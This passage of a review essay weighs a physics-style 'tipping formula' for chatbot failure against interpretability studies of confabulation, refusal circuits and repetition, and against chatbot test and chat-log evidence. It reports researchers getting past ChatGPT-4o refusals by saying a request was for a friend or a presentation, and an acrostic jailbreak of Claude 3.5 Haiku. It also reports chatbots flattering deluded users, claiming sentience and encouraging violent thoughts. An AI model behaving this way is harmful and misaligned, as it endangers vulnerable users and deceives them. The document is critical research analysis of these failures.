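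$$r_{\text{steered}} = r + \alpha d \qquad\qquad r_{\text{ablated}} = r - (r\cdot d)\,d$$

If the output changes as the label predicts, and changes much less with a random direction, the feature probably has a causal role.

Circuit tracing connects features into chains. The method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces a model's MLP layers with a more readable substitute built from features. It then estimates how much each feature contributed to the others and to the output on one prompt, and shows the result in a diagram called an attribution graph. The graph describes the substitute, so researchers still have to check it by steering the real model. The method also copies the attention weights from the real model without explaining them, and this gap matters here because the rival theory is about attention.

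### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, the model continued with "pickleball". It had no information about any Michael Batkin, but a sport nearly always follows such words. When asked in the chat format which sport he plays, the model apologized and wrote that it could find no record of him.

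The attribution graph for the apology contains two competing paths. Features related to sports push the model toward naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly toward the apology. Features that respond to the chat format activate the "can't answer" group, so refusal seems to be the assistant's default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further.

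The same question about Michael Jordan activates features for known names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this by steering the known-answer features. When they turned these features up on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned them down on the Jordan question, it sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical".

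Confabulation can then occur when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. It declined when asked for one by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and turning them down far enough produced a refusal. Turning them up for Batson produced an invented answer, and turning them up further strengthened the effect.

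Turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude from this that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also traced only one confabulation that they hadn't induced themselves, the Karpathy answer.

Another team had already found something similar in open models, which makes the account more credible. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two sizes of Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the middle layers, they found two features that work across all four categories, one active almost only on known names and the other almost only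 on unknown ones. The feature for unknown names responds to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men".

They then steered Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the unknown-name feature raised refusals to nearly 100 per cent, and removing its direction from the model's weights cut them sharply. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, although this is the effect that matters most for confabulation. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vector was also about twice as long as the internal vector it was added to, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the direction can affect refusals than that it normally does.

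Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, yet they control refusals in the chat-trained version. Chat training therefore seems to connect an existing signal about familiar names to a new behaviour. Johnson and Huo tested the tipping formula on GPT-2 and Pythia, which never had such training, so the two accounts have so far been tested on different kinds of model. GPT-2 and Pythia may well represent unfamiliar names, but they presumably have no default refusal to switch off.

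### Neurons associated with confabulation

Other researchers look for individual neurons, the single numbers inside an MLP layer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six models each trivia question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting ignorance. They trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using as few neurons as possible, and it needed fewer than one in 1,000 of the model's neurons.

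On new trivia questions, where guessing would be right half the time, the classifiers were right 70 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, five of the classifiers scored 72 to 97 per cent, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43 per cent, worse than guessing. All the classifiers read the neurons while the model is writing its answer, so they detect false answers as they are written and don't predict them beforehand.

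When Gao and colleagues amplified these neurons, the models more often accepted false premises, followed misleading text, gave in to users who objected to correct answers, and complied with harmful requests. The researchers call this over-compliance. As in the work on familiar names, the problem is a failure to decline rather than a special process for producing falsehoods.

Two follow-up studies weaken the claim that these particular neurons are where confabulation happens. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) also detected false answers this way in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, but 19 of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma 3 4B correlated strongly with neurons outside the selection. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave noticeably different sets. Their classifier probably picks a few representatives from large groups of similar neurons.

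Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy on trivia slightly, from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, whereas one might expect it to rise if the neurons caused errors. Switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2 per cent. Cavus and colleagues count a refusal as incorrect, so the drop could mean that the model refused more often, as one would expect if the neurons cause over-compliance, or that it lost some ability. Separate counts of refusals and false answers would settle this.

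Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six kinds of task in five models. The classifiers had an average AUC of 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others (0.5 is chance). They conclude that confabulation has no universal neural signature. But their tasks include judging the tone of financial news and finding security flaws in code, where a wrong label is an error but not really a confabulation. On factual questions, Gao and colleagues found that classifiers trained on trivia also worked on biomedicine.

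### What a model's state reveals before the first word

In 2026 several groups examined newer models at the moment after they have read a question and before they write anything. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 models. Half the task was to recognize questions with no available answer, for example because the researchers had removed a necessary document. They sorted the vocabulary into tokens that begin an admission of ignorance ($\mathcal{A}$) and all others ($\mathcal{C}$), and compared the highest score $z$ in each group:

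$$\Delta = \max_{t\in\mathcal{C}} z_t - \max_{t\in\mathcal{A}} z_t$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model is about to answer. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases, so in these short responses, models rarely switch between answering and abstaining after the first token. On average, 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions had a positive $\Delta$.

The researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP layer to find which components were responsible. They trained the gates to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, and looked for gates that resisted being forced open or shut. About 5 per cent of the components mattered. Those that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Nguyen and colleagues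 describe confabulation as a failure of control, because the information that a question has no answer is present but doesn't determine the output.

That fits their measurements, but the labels for the two groups are doubtful. Removing the components that supposedly favour answering should have made the models answer less, yet switches from abstaining to answering (31.7 per cent) were far more common than the reverse (3.4 per cent). Their explanation is that these components help to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If so, "favouring answers" describes only part of what the components do.

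Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked how much of this information comes from the model's internal state and how much anyone could guess from the question. Models are more likely to refuse a question that mentions 2025, for example. Using 784 questions, he compared a simple classifier on the internal state with four classifiers that saw only the question. The internal-state classifier was better at predicting whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer, beating the best of the other four by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. This comparison is stricter than most in the field, and it shows an effect that is real but much smaller than the raw accuracy suggests.

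The wrong answers in his data largely fit the familiar-name account. Qwen3-1.7B got about two thirds of the obscure older questions wrong and refused none of them. For example, when asked who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong man, a case where the award is familiar but the model lacks the fact. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, so a recent date may trigger its refusals more than ignorance does.

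Steering also had a limited effect. Pushing Qwen's internal state toward refusal made it begin with the words of a refusal, but only about a third of the full responses were refusals. In the others, it went back to answering. Forcing the opening words without changing the internal state gave the same proportion. Kazei concludes that the steering direction controls how the response opens, not the knowledge behind it. He found no single feature for confabulation in Qwen, which seems to confabulate by trying to answer as usual without the fact it needs.

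The internal directions for refusing because of ignorance and refusing because of danger also overlap. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 213 sets of closely matched prompts. In six models, the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, and they became more distinct in later layers. This overlap makes Johnson and Huo's axis from desired to undesired output harder to interpret, because that axis also overlapped with a refusal direction on sensitive subjects. A shift along it could reflect a change in the model's willingness to answer, with no change in how true the answer would be.

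### Repetition circuits

Researchers have traced repetition to different components, called induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If a text contains "Michael Jordan" and the model has just written "Michael" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Jordan". This helps keep names consistent, but it also makes any repeated phrase more likely to repeat again.

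Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models and compared the activity of every MLP neuron in the 30 tokens before and after the repetition began. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity kept climbing as the repetition went on. The last layer contained the most of these neurons, and the middle layers had a second, smaller peak. Switching them off at the start of a loop reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings, so most of the looping has other causes.

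In a typical example, after the neurons were turned on, the model finished its sentence and then began copying text from before the intervention. The neurons seem to encourage copying in general, not any particular phrase. However, activating random neurons also caused many loops, so a model may fall into repetition whenever something disturbs its internal state.

This is the closest mechanistic counterpart to an attractor. Each copy strengthens the parts that produce the next one, and *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the probability of repeating the same content rises rapidly once repetition begins. The output D in Johnson and Huo's example behaves this way after the tip. Before the tip, though, induction heads have the opposite effect to the one in their formula. In the formula, each copy of B brings the output closer to D, whereas an induction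 head that has seen B follow B favours another B. The one-head derivation can't include this effect, because an induction head relies on an earlier head to mark which token came before each position.

A known failure comes closer to the formula's prediction. When a model has to repeat one word many times, it may suddenly stop and write something unrelated. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces this to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract heavy attention regardless of their meaning. The sink is normally the marker that opens the text. In LLaMA-2, the internal vectors of a repeated word grow longer with each repetition until they are about as long as the marker's, and later attention heads then treat the word as a sink too. Ablation experiments support this explanation.

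Here the accumulation of identical tokens does change the output, but the cause differs from the one in the formula. The formula gives every copy of B the same fixed vector, while in LLaMA-2 the vectors change with the number of copies. The failure also requires many repetitions of one word, which a normal answer doesn't contain.

It remains unclear why models develop loops. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanation, one attributing loops to repetition in the training text and the other to the trained network. Supporters of the first have shown that models trained on more repetitive text write more repetitively, but they haven't measured how much the network's size and design contribute. Reasoning models can also loop by repeating meaningful steps in different words, and *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports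 that the usual filters for repeated phrases miss these loops.

Missing knowledge could lead to both repetition loops and confabulation. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* reviews the hypothesis that models repeat earlier text when they can't find a plausible continuation. If so, a model that lacks a fact might either invent one or start to loop, depending on its training and settings. The two outcomes would still involve different circuits, and a forecast of one would not apply to the other.

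### How the predictions differ

The interpretability studies mostly examined short answers. Extending the familiar-name account to a longer answer requires an assumption, namely that the model handles each new detail in the way it handled the original question. On that assumption, the two accounts make different predictions:

| | One-head tipping formula | Familiar-name account |
|---|---|---|
| What competes | desired and undesired content | answering and admitting ignorance |
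| What changes the balance | copies of the desired output | how familiar the subject is |
| Where a long answer goes wrong | after $n^*$ desired outputs | at a detail that the model can't recall |
| Effect of adding correct sentences first | the error comes closer | none |
| Effect of supplying the missing fact in the prompt | depends on its vector | the error usually disappears |

The evidence on timing favours the familiar-name account for short answers, because the choice between answering and abstaining can mostly be read before the model produces its first token. Whether an answer will be true or false is harder to read in advance. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma chat model that is active on text about undisclosed or unknown things, and it predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. Kazei found that, on his own set of questions, the internal state of Qwen3-1.7B added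 at most about 3 percentage points to what the question alone predicted. On two standard sets of questions, the internal state of Llama 3.2 3B added 21 to 25 points, which was 5.7 times Qwen's margin on one set and 2.2 times on the other. Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they tended to answer wrongly, which might explain the difference.

These findings don't rule out an error that builds up over a long answer. Johnson and Huo's formula also allows errors from the first token, as in most of their test cases. Those cases can't distinguish between the explanations, because a familiar-name failure would look the same.

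Both attention heads and MLP layers take part in the decision. MLP layers make up about a quarter of the components in the circuit that Nguyen and colleagues found, but only 3 per cent of the components in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 MLP layers and 1,024 attention heads. Each MLP layer is also much larger than a head. In Gemma 2, heads and MLP layers work together. Early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads fetch facts from that position. Turning up the unknown-name feature makes the later heads attend less to the name, even a famous one. Attention matters in both accounts, but here it matters because it retrieves facts, which the one-head formula leaves out. GPT-2 still looped when Huo and Johnson removed its MLP layers, but that is evidence about repetition, not recall.

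A transformer represents whatever it represents about a name in vectors, so explanations based on missing knowledge and on vector geometry partly overlap. If $r$ is the final internal vector and $u_c$ and $u_a$ are the scoring vectors of the best answering and abstaining tokens, then, apart from a constant, $\Delta = r\cdot(u_c-u_a)$. Johnson and Huo's order parameter, $C\cdot(D-B)$, is also a difference between two dot products. The explanations differ on what moves the vector. In the interpretability experiments, it is the familiarity of the subject.

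A statistical theory explains why models guess without assuming any sudden transition. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves a lower limit on how often a model produces false statements if its probabilities match how often its statements are true. According to *Innovation* (2026), this rate is roughly the share of facts that never appeared in the training data. Researchers can estimate that share from the facts that appeared exactly once, which *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) calls monofacts. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get about a fifth of birthdays wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to other kinds of error and show that it would hold even for error-free training data and for models that aren't transformers. They add that most tests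 reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting it doesn't know. The theory predicts how often a model gets a kind of fact wrong, but not where in an answer the errors fall. It fits well with the familiar-name account, because models don't learn some rare facts, training and grading encourage them to guess, and the refusal circuit stops them only some of the time.

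The tipping account could also be partly right even if the other account holds. Confident, correct statements might strengthen the model's tendency to keep answering, making it less likely to decline when it reaches a gap in its knowledge. Good output would then contribute to the error, as Johnson and Huo propose, but the error would still occur at the gap.

### Limits of the circuit evidence

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. This is true of the work on confabulation, nearly all of which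 concerns short questions with a single answer. Most of it also uses models far smaller than today's leading ones. Nguyen and colleagues extended their method to models of 27 and 35 billion parameters, but they studied only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones.

No interpretability study has predicted the step at which a long answer will become false. The closest example is a response in which Claude 3.5 Haiku switched in the opposite direction, from bad output to good. A user had hidden a dangerous word in the initials of four other words and asked for instructions. The model spelled out the word, began to comply, and refused at the start of its next sentence. According to the attribution graph, features for harmful requests became active only after the model had restated the request in its own words. Features for the start of a new sentence then helped to trigger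 the refusal. When the user also asked for no punctuation, the model complied for longer.

This is a sudden shift within one answer, with a partly known cause and a rough rule for its timing. The model's own text supplied a missing piece of information, and the model could act on it at a sentence boundary. This cause has little in common with accumulating copies of one output. Lindsey and colleagues add that the key step seems to involve attention patterns, which their graphs don't explain.

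### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A direct test would vary knowledge and position independently. Researchers could take an open assistant and ask it many separate questions about well-known people, repeating each one to establish which facts it reliably gets right and which it gets wrong. They would then ask for ten facts about one person in a fixed order, placing a chosen fact either second or ninth. The other nine would be facts that the model knows. Let $p$ be the chance that the model states the chosen fact wrongly, $k$ the number of correct statements before it, and $u$ equal to 1 if the model lacks the fact and 0 if it has it. The results could be fitted to

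$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 u + \beta_2 k + \beta_3 uk$$

The familiar-name account predicts a large $\beta_1$, with $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ near zero. The tipping account predicts a positive $\beta_2$, because a long run of correct statements should eventually cause errors even on facts the model has learned. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_3$ are positive but $\beta_2$ is not, correct statements make the model more likely to guess at facts it hasn't learned, but don't cause errors on those it has. About 140 facts in each position would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in errors from 5 to 15 per cent.

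Another version should replace the earlier statements with neutral text to control for length. Researchers could also turn down the known-name features just before the model reaches a missing fact. If the output then marks that fact as unknown and continues correctly with the rest of the list, the refusal circuit can operate in the middle of an answer as well as at the beginning.

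## Evidence from chatbot conversations and the claims made from it

Johnson and Huo tested their formula on base models, but they argue that it also explains failures in commercial chatbots. Their evidence for this comes mostly from records that other groups collected. A campaign group tested how ChatGPT answers dangerous questions, and a team led from Stanford analysed the chat logs of people who had become deluded.

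### Harmful advice from ChatGPT-4o

For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. They sent each prompt 20 times to ChatGPT-4o at a sampling temperature of 1, and labelled a response harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. By that standard, 638 of the 1,200 responses (53 per cent) were harmful.

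The researchers also posed as three 13-year-olds in live chats of up to two hours each. When ChatGPT refused a request, they got an answer by saying they needed it for a friend or a presentation. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that the chatbot also frequently shared helpful information, such as a crisis hotline. OpenAI responded that it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who mention self-harm to seek help.

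The outcome depended heavily on the prompt. For 24 of the 60 prompts, none of the 20 responses was harmful. All 638 harmful responses were among the 720 responses to the other 36 prompts, a rate of 89 per cent.

The researchers didn't score accuracy, so these figures don't measure confabulation. One prompt asked how much alcohol it takes to get drunk, and an accurate answer could count as harmful. Another asked for a poem. The 1,200 responses don't show tipping either, because the researchers labelled each response as a whole and didn't record where the harm began.

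### Four resemblances to the formula

In *Competition for attention*, Johnson and Huo list four features of this study that fit their formula:

- The rate of harmful responses varied by subject, from 44 per cent for self-harm to 66 per cent for eating disorders.
- Small changes to a request could turn a refusal into an answer.
- The harm became more severe as conversations went on.
- Repeating the same prompt could give mixed results.

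They had neither ChatGPT-4o's vectors nor the full transcripts, so they compared general patterns and didn't calculate $n^*$. They argue that each of the four features follows from a different part of the formula and that the features are "not generic properties of language models".

At least two of them would appear in almost any model. Any model will sometimes answer the same prompt differently at a temperature of 1, and safety training will work better on some subjects than on others. The escalation partly reflects how the researchers ran the chats. They worked from a prepared list of prompts and followed ChatGPT's suggestions when they thought this could produce new harmful content. Even so, the harm didn't always get worse. In the chat about drugs and alcohol, ChatGPT gave doses for mixing substances after 12 minutes and advice on hiding drunkenness at school after 40.

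Johnson and Huo also report that the ChatGPT-4o conversations alternate between good and bad output, as an extended version of their theory predicts. If both steady escalation and alternation count as support, it is hard to say which pattern would count against the theory.

The effect of small changes in wording is hard to explain with the formula. By Johnson and Huo's own argument about politeness, the words "for a presentation" should hardly affect the output, because they have little to do with drugs or dieting. Yet they turned refusals into answers. Safety training is a simpler explanation, because it trains a model to respond according to the apparent reason for a request, and these words change that reason.

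In the *Fusion-fission* paper, Johnson and Huo also took eight prompts from the live chats, computed their vectors in Pythia-12B as a stand-in for ChatGPT, and found that all eight leaned toward the harmful basin. They give a p-value of 0.004, which again treats each case as a coin flip. But they tested no prompts that had led to safe answers, so a rule that always predicts harm would also have scored eight out of eight. The Center has published all 60 prompts. Anyone who also had the harm rate for each one could check whether leaning toward the harmful basin distinguishes the 36 prompts that produced harmful responses from the 24 that didn't.

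Johnson and Huo also cite a second study by the Center, *Killer Apps*, in which researchers posed as people planning violent attacks and escalated their requests in four stages. The rate of harmful responses ranged from 31 per cent for Claude to 100 per cent for Perplexity. Johnson and Huo see failures at ten companies as a sign of a shared mechanism. That mechanism can't explain why Perplexity failed about three times as often as Claude, a difference they attribute to how companies train and deploy their models.

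### Chat logs from people who became deluded

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of them came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The researchers read the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a romantic declaration or a suicidal thought. They then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply the codes to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's agreement with the researchers was 0.566, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers' agreement with one another was slightly higher, at 0.613.

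Signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement, appeared in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of theirs. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

These figures don't measure how often chatbots encourage delusions in general. Moore and colleagues excluded logs with no evidence of delusions, and they say their aim is descriptive.

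The logs are closer to confabulation than the harmful advice is. One chatbot told a user, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding", a fluent but unsupported claim presented as true. But the codes also cover flattery and declarations of love, and they don't directly measure accuracy. When a chatbot made false claims, it often seems to have been going along with the user, which is different from making up a fact it doesn't know.

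### Whether bad messages lead to more bad messages

Johnson and Huo used these logs to test a version of their theory for whole conversations. They used the Stanford codes to mark each of 207,443 chatbot messages from 3,278 conversations as undesired or not. They then fitted a regression to see what predicts an undesired message. The results are odds ratios, where 2 means that the odds of an undesired message double and 1 means no effect.

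| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesired | 4.7 | 3.5 to 6.4 |
| User's latest message was undesired | 2.7 | 1.7 to 4.2 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

They argue that only their theory predicts this order. If long conversations degraded a model's output, length should matter. If the model reacted mainly to the latest message, the second ratio should be the largest, and if conversations simply stayed on one topic, the first two ratios should be about equal.

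A much simpler account predicts the same order. Suppose each chatbot message has a 20 per cent chance of being undesired in half of all conversations and a 60 per cent chance in the other half, because the users or subjects differ. Suppose also that earlier messages don't affect these chances. The share of earlier messages that were undesired would still be a strong predictor, because it indicates which kind of conversation this is, and the odds of an undesired message are six times as high in the second kind. Length would have no predictive value, but the second predictor would matter too if the model also responds to what the user has just written.

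The ratios are also hard to compare because their sizes depend on the units. If 4.7 is the ratio for going from 0% to 100% undesired content, a rise of 20 percentage points would multiply the odds by only 1.36, much less than the effect of one undesired user message.

The result for length is also inconclusive, because the regression holds the share of earlier undesired content constant. If long conversations go wrong because such content builds up, this adjustment hides the effect. Moore and colleagues found that romantic messages and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, though these messages may also have kept users talking.

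Imitation would also produce the main finding, because a conversation full of claims about sentient machines makes more such claims likely. The user can add to this. Yildirim (2026), in *Researchers Identify 3 Key Drivers Behind 'AI Psychosis'*, reports that a British and German review of documented cases describes an "amplification spiral" between user and chatbot that starts with the chatbot's mimicry of human speech.

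Johnson and Huo's theory does include imitation, but the part that makes it distinctive is something else. If a share $f$ of the conversation is undesired and the rest is desired, their order parameter becomes

$$x = B\cdot(D-B) + f\,|D-B|^2$$

The second term always grows with $f$, whatever the vectors are, so the theory would predict that bad content leads to more bad content even if good content never did. The claim that good output leads to bad output depends on the first term being positive, which the regression doesn't test. Researchers could test it with the same logs by looking only at conversations with no undesired message so far and checking whether the chance of a first one rises with the number of good messages. A rise would be strong evidence for the claim, because the conversations most prone to trouble would drop out early, lowering the chance among those that remain.

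Johnson and Huo also predicted that a chatbot would tend to stay in undesired output once it got there. They found a correlation of 0.09 between the labels of consecutive chatbot messages, compared with −0.07 when they shuffled the labels within each conversation. With so many messages, chance can't explain the difference, but it is small. Ten good messages followed by ten bad ones would give a correlation of 0.85. Labelling errors lower the measured value, but probably not by that much, so these chatbots seem to have moved in and out of undesired output instead of shifting once and staying there.

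Some of the link may come from the labeling. Gemini read the three preceding messages when it coded each one, so an alarming user message could have made the reply look worse. The usual methods for grouped data also tend to understate uncertainty with only 19 participants, so the p-value of about $3\times10^{-23}$ for the first predictor is much too small.

Johnson and Huo describe the result as a prediction made eleven months in advance, because they posted the *Jekyll-and-Hyde* paper in April 2025 and the Stanford study appeared in March 2026. Although the formula predates the data, the test does not, because it depends on which of the Stanford codes count as undesired, and nobody outside the Stanford project could decide that before seeing the codes. The April paper also concerns a response that tips partway through, not a conversation in which a user keeps writing.

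### From the papers to the headlines

In 2025, the publicity was mainly about falsehood. In May, George Washington University announced a formula to "pinpoint the moment" when a model starts producing misinformation and other negative content. In September, Hunter wrote that it predicts the exact moment when an AI system will tip from accuracy into fabrication, and SecurityWeek discussed it as a way to detect hallucinations. The physicists' laboratory website promotes NeuroEdge's *Physics Breakthrough Reveals Why AI Systems Can Suddenly Turn On You*, which claims the formula predicts "exactly when" ChatGPT will turn harmful. The published evidence at that point was mostly the derivation and worked examples with invented vectors.

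Johnson and Huo write in the abstract of *Multispin Physics* that output tipping from correct to misleading or wrong reportedly caused $67 billion in losses and several deaths in 2024. But losses from bad output aren't evidence of tipping, because the output may have been bad from the start.

George Washington University's *The Hidden Tipping Point Inside AI Medical Advice* (2026) applies the idea to health information. It again cites "overstretched" attention as the cause, which the formula doesn't describe. It came out 13 days before the first systematic test on complete models, and that test's only health question was whether vaccines are dangerous.

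By October 2026, news headlines were using the word "rogue", as in Talker News' *Simple formula could predict when AI chatbots will go 'rogue'* (2026) and Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. Townsend (2026), in *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad*, was more careful and specified models that run locally. The headline of Pérez Colomé's *La IA no distingue el bien del mal* (2026) claims that the two physicists have exposed what big companies want to hide, although their tests used openly available models. In those tests, "going rogue" could mean that GPT-2 wrote that the Earth is flat, though to many readers the phrase suggests a machine that defies its makers.

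The meaning of "bad" had also changed. Johnson and Huo told Europa Press that good and bad answers don't necessarily mean true and false ones, and Johnson's main examples were answers that are correct but dangerous. This meaning matches the algebra better than the 2025 publicity did, but it means the October results don't support the earlier claim about fabrication. Europa Press quotes only the two physicists. It repeats their statement that independent tests of leading commercial chatbots showed exactly the patterns the formula suggests, which claims much more than a few qualitative resemblances.

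The papers describe a narrower scope than the headlines do, and neither claims to cover every failure. *Competition for attention* attributes "a large class" of dangerous tipping to competition for attention, and *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* refers to "a broad class".

### Declared interests and legal responsibility

In *Competition for attention*, Johnson declares that he co-founded d-AI-ta Consulting LLC, which aims to give practical advice on using AI, but says it isn't directly related to the paper. Huo declares no competing interests, and the work had no outside funding. The consultancy is relevant because the paper proposes a cheap monitor that a company deploying AI might want, but it is no reason to doubt the algebra or the data. The Center for Countering Digital Hate has a different kind of interest because it campaigns for regulation. In *Is ChatGPT a real or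 fake friend?* (2025), it blames the harmful answers on deliberate design choices.

Johnson and Huo suggest that users could adapt their formula to the laws of different places by choosing B and D to match. This would be difficult because whether advice is lawful often depends on who is asking and what they intend to do, and an average of sample phrases doesn't contain that information.

The formula could matter more in disputes over liability. A company's responsibility for harm often depends on whether it could have foreseen the harm and prevented it at a reasonable cost. A lawyer could argue that if simple arithmetic predicts when chatbots fail, their failures are a foreseeable engineering risk rather than freak accidents. But companies already had plenty of warning without a formula. Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, whose allegations included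 delusions and suicide, and a letter the next month in which 42 US attorneys general demanded safeguards from chatbot developers.

The formula would be more relevant to whether the manufacturer could have prevented the harm. If a phone could run a reliable alarm at almost no cost, a manufacturer would find it harder to justify leaving it out. But the person suing would first have to show that the alarm works on the chatbot in question, and Johnson and Huo haven't yet tested it on any commercial chatbot.
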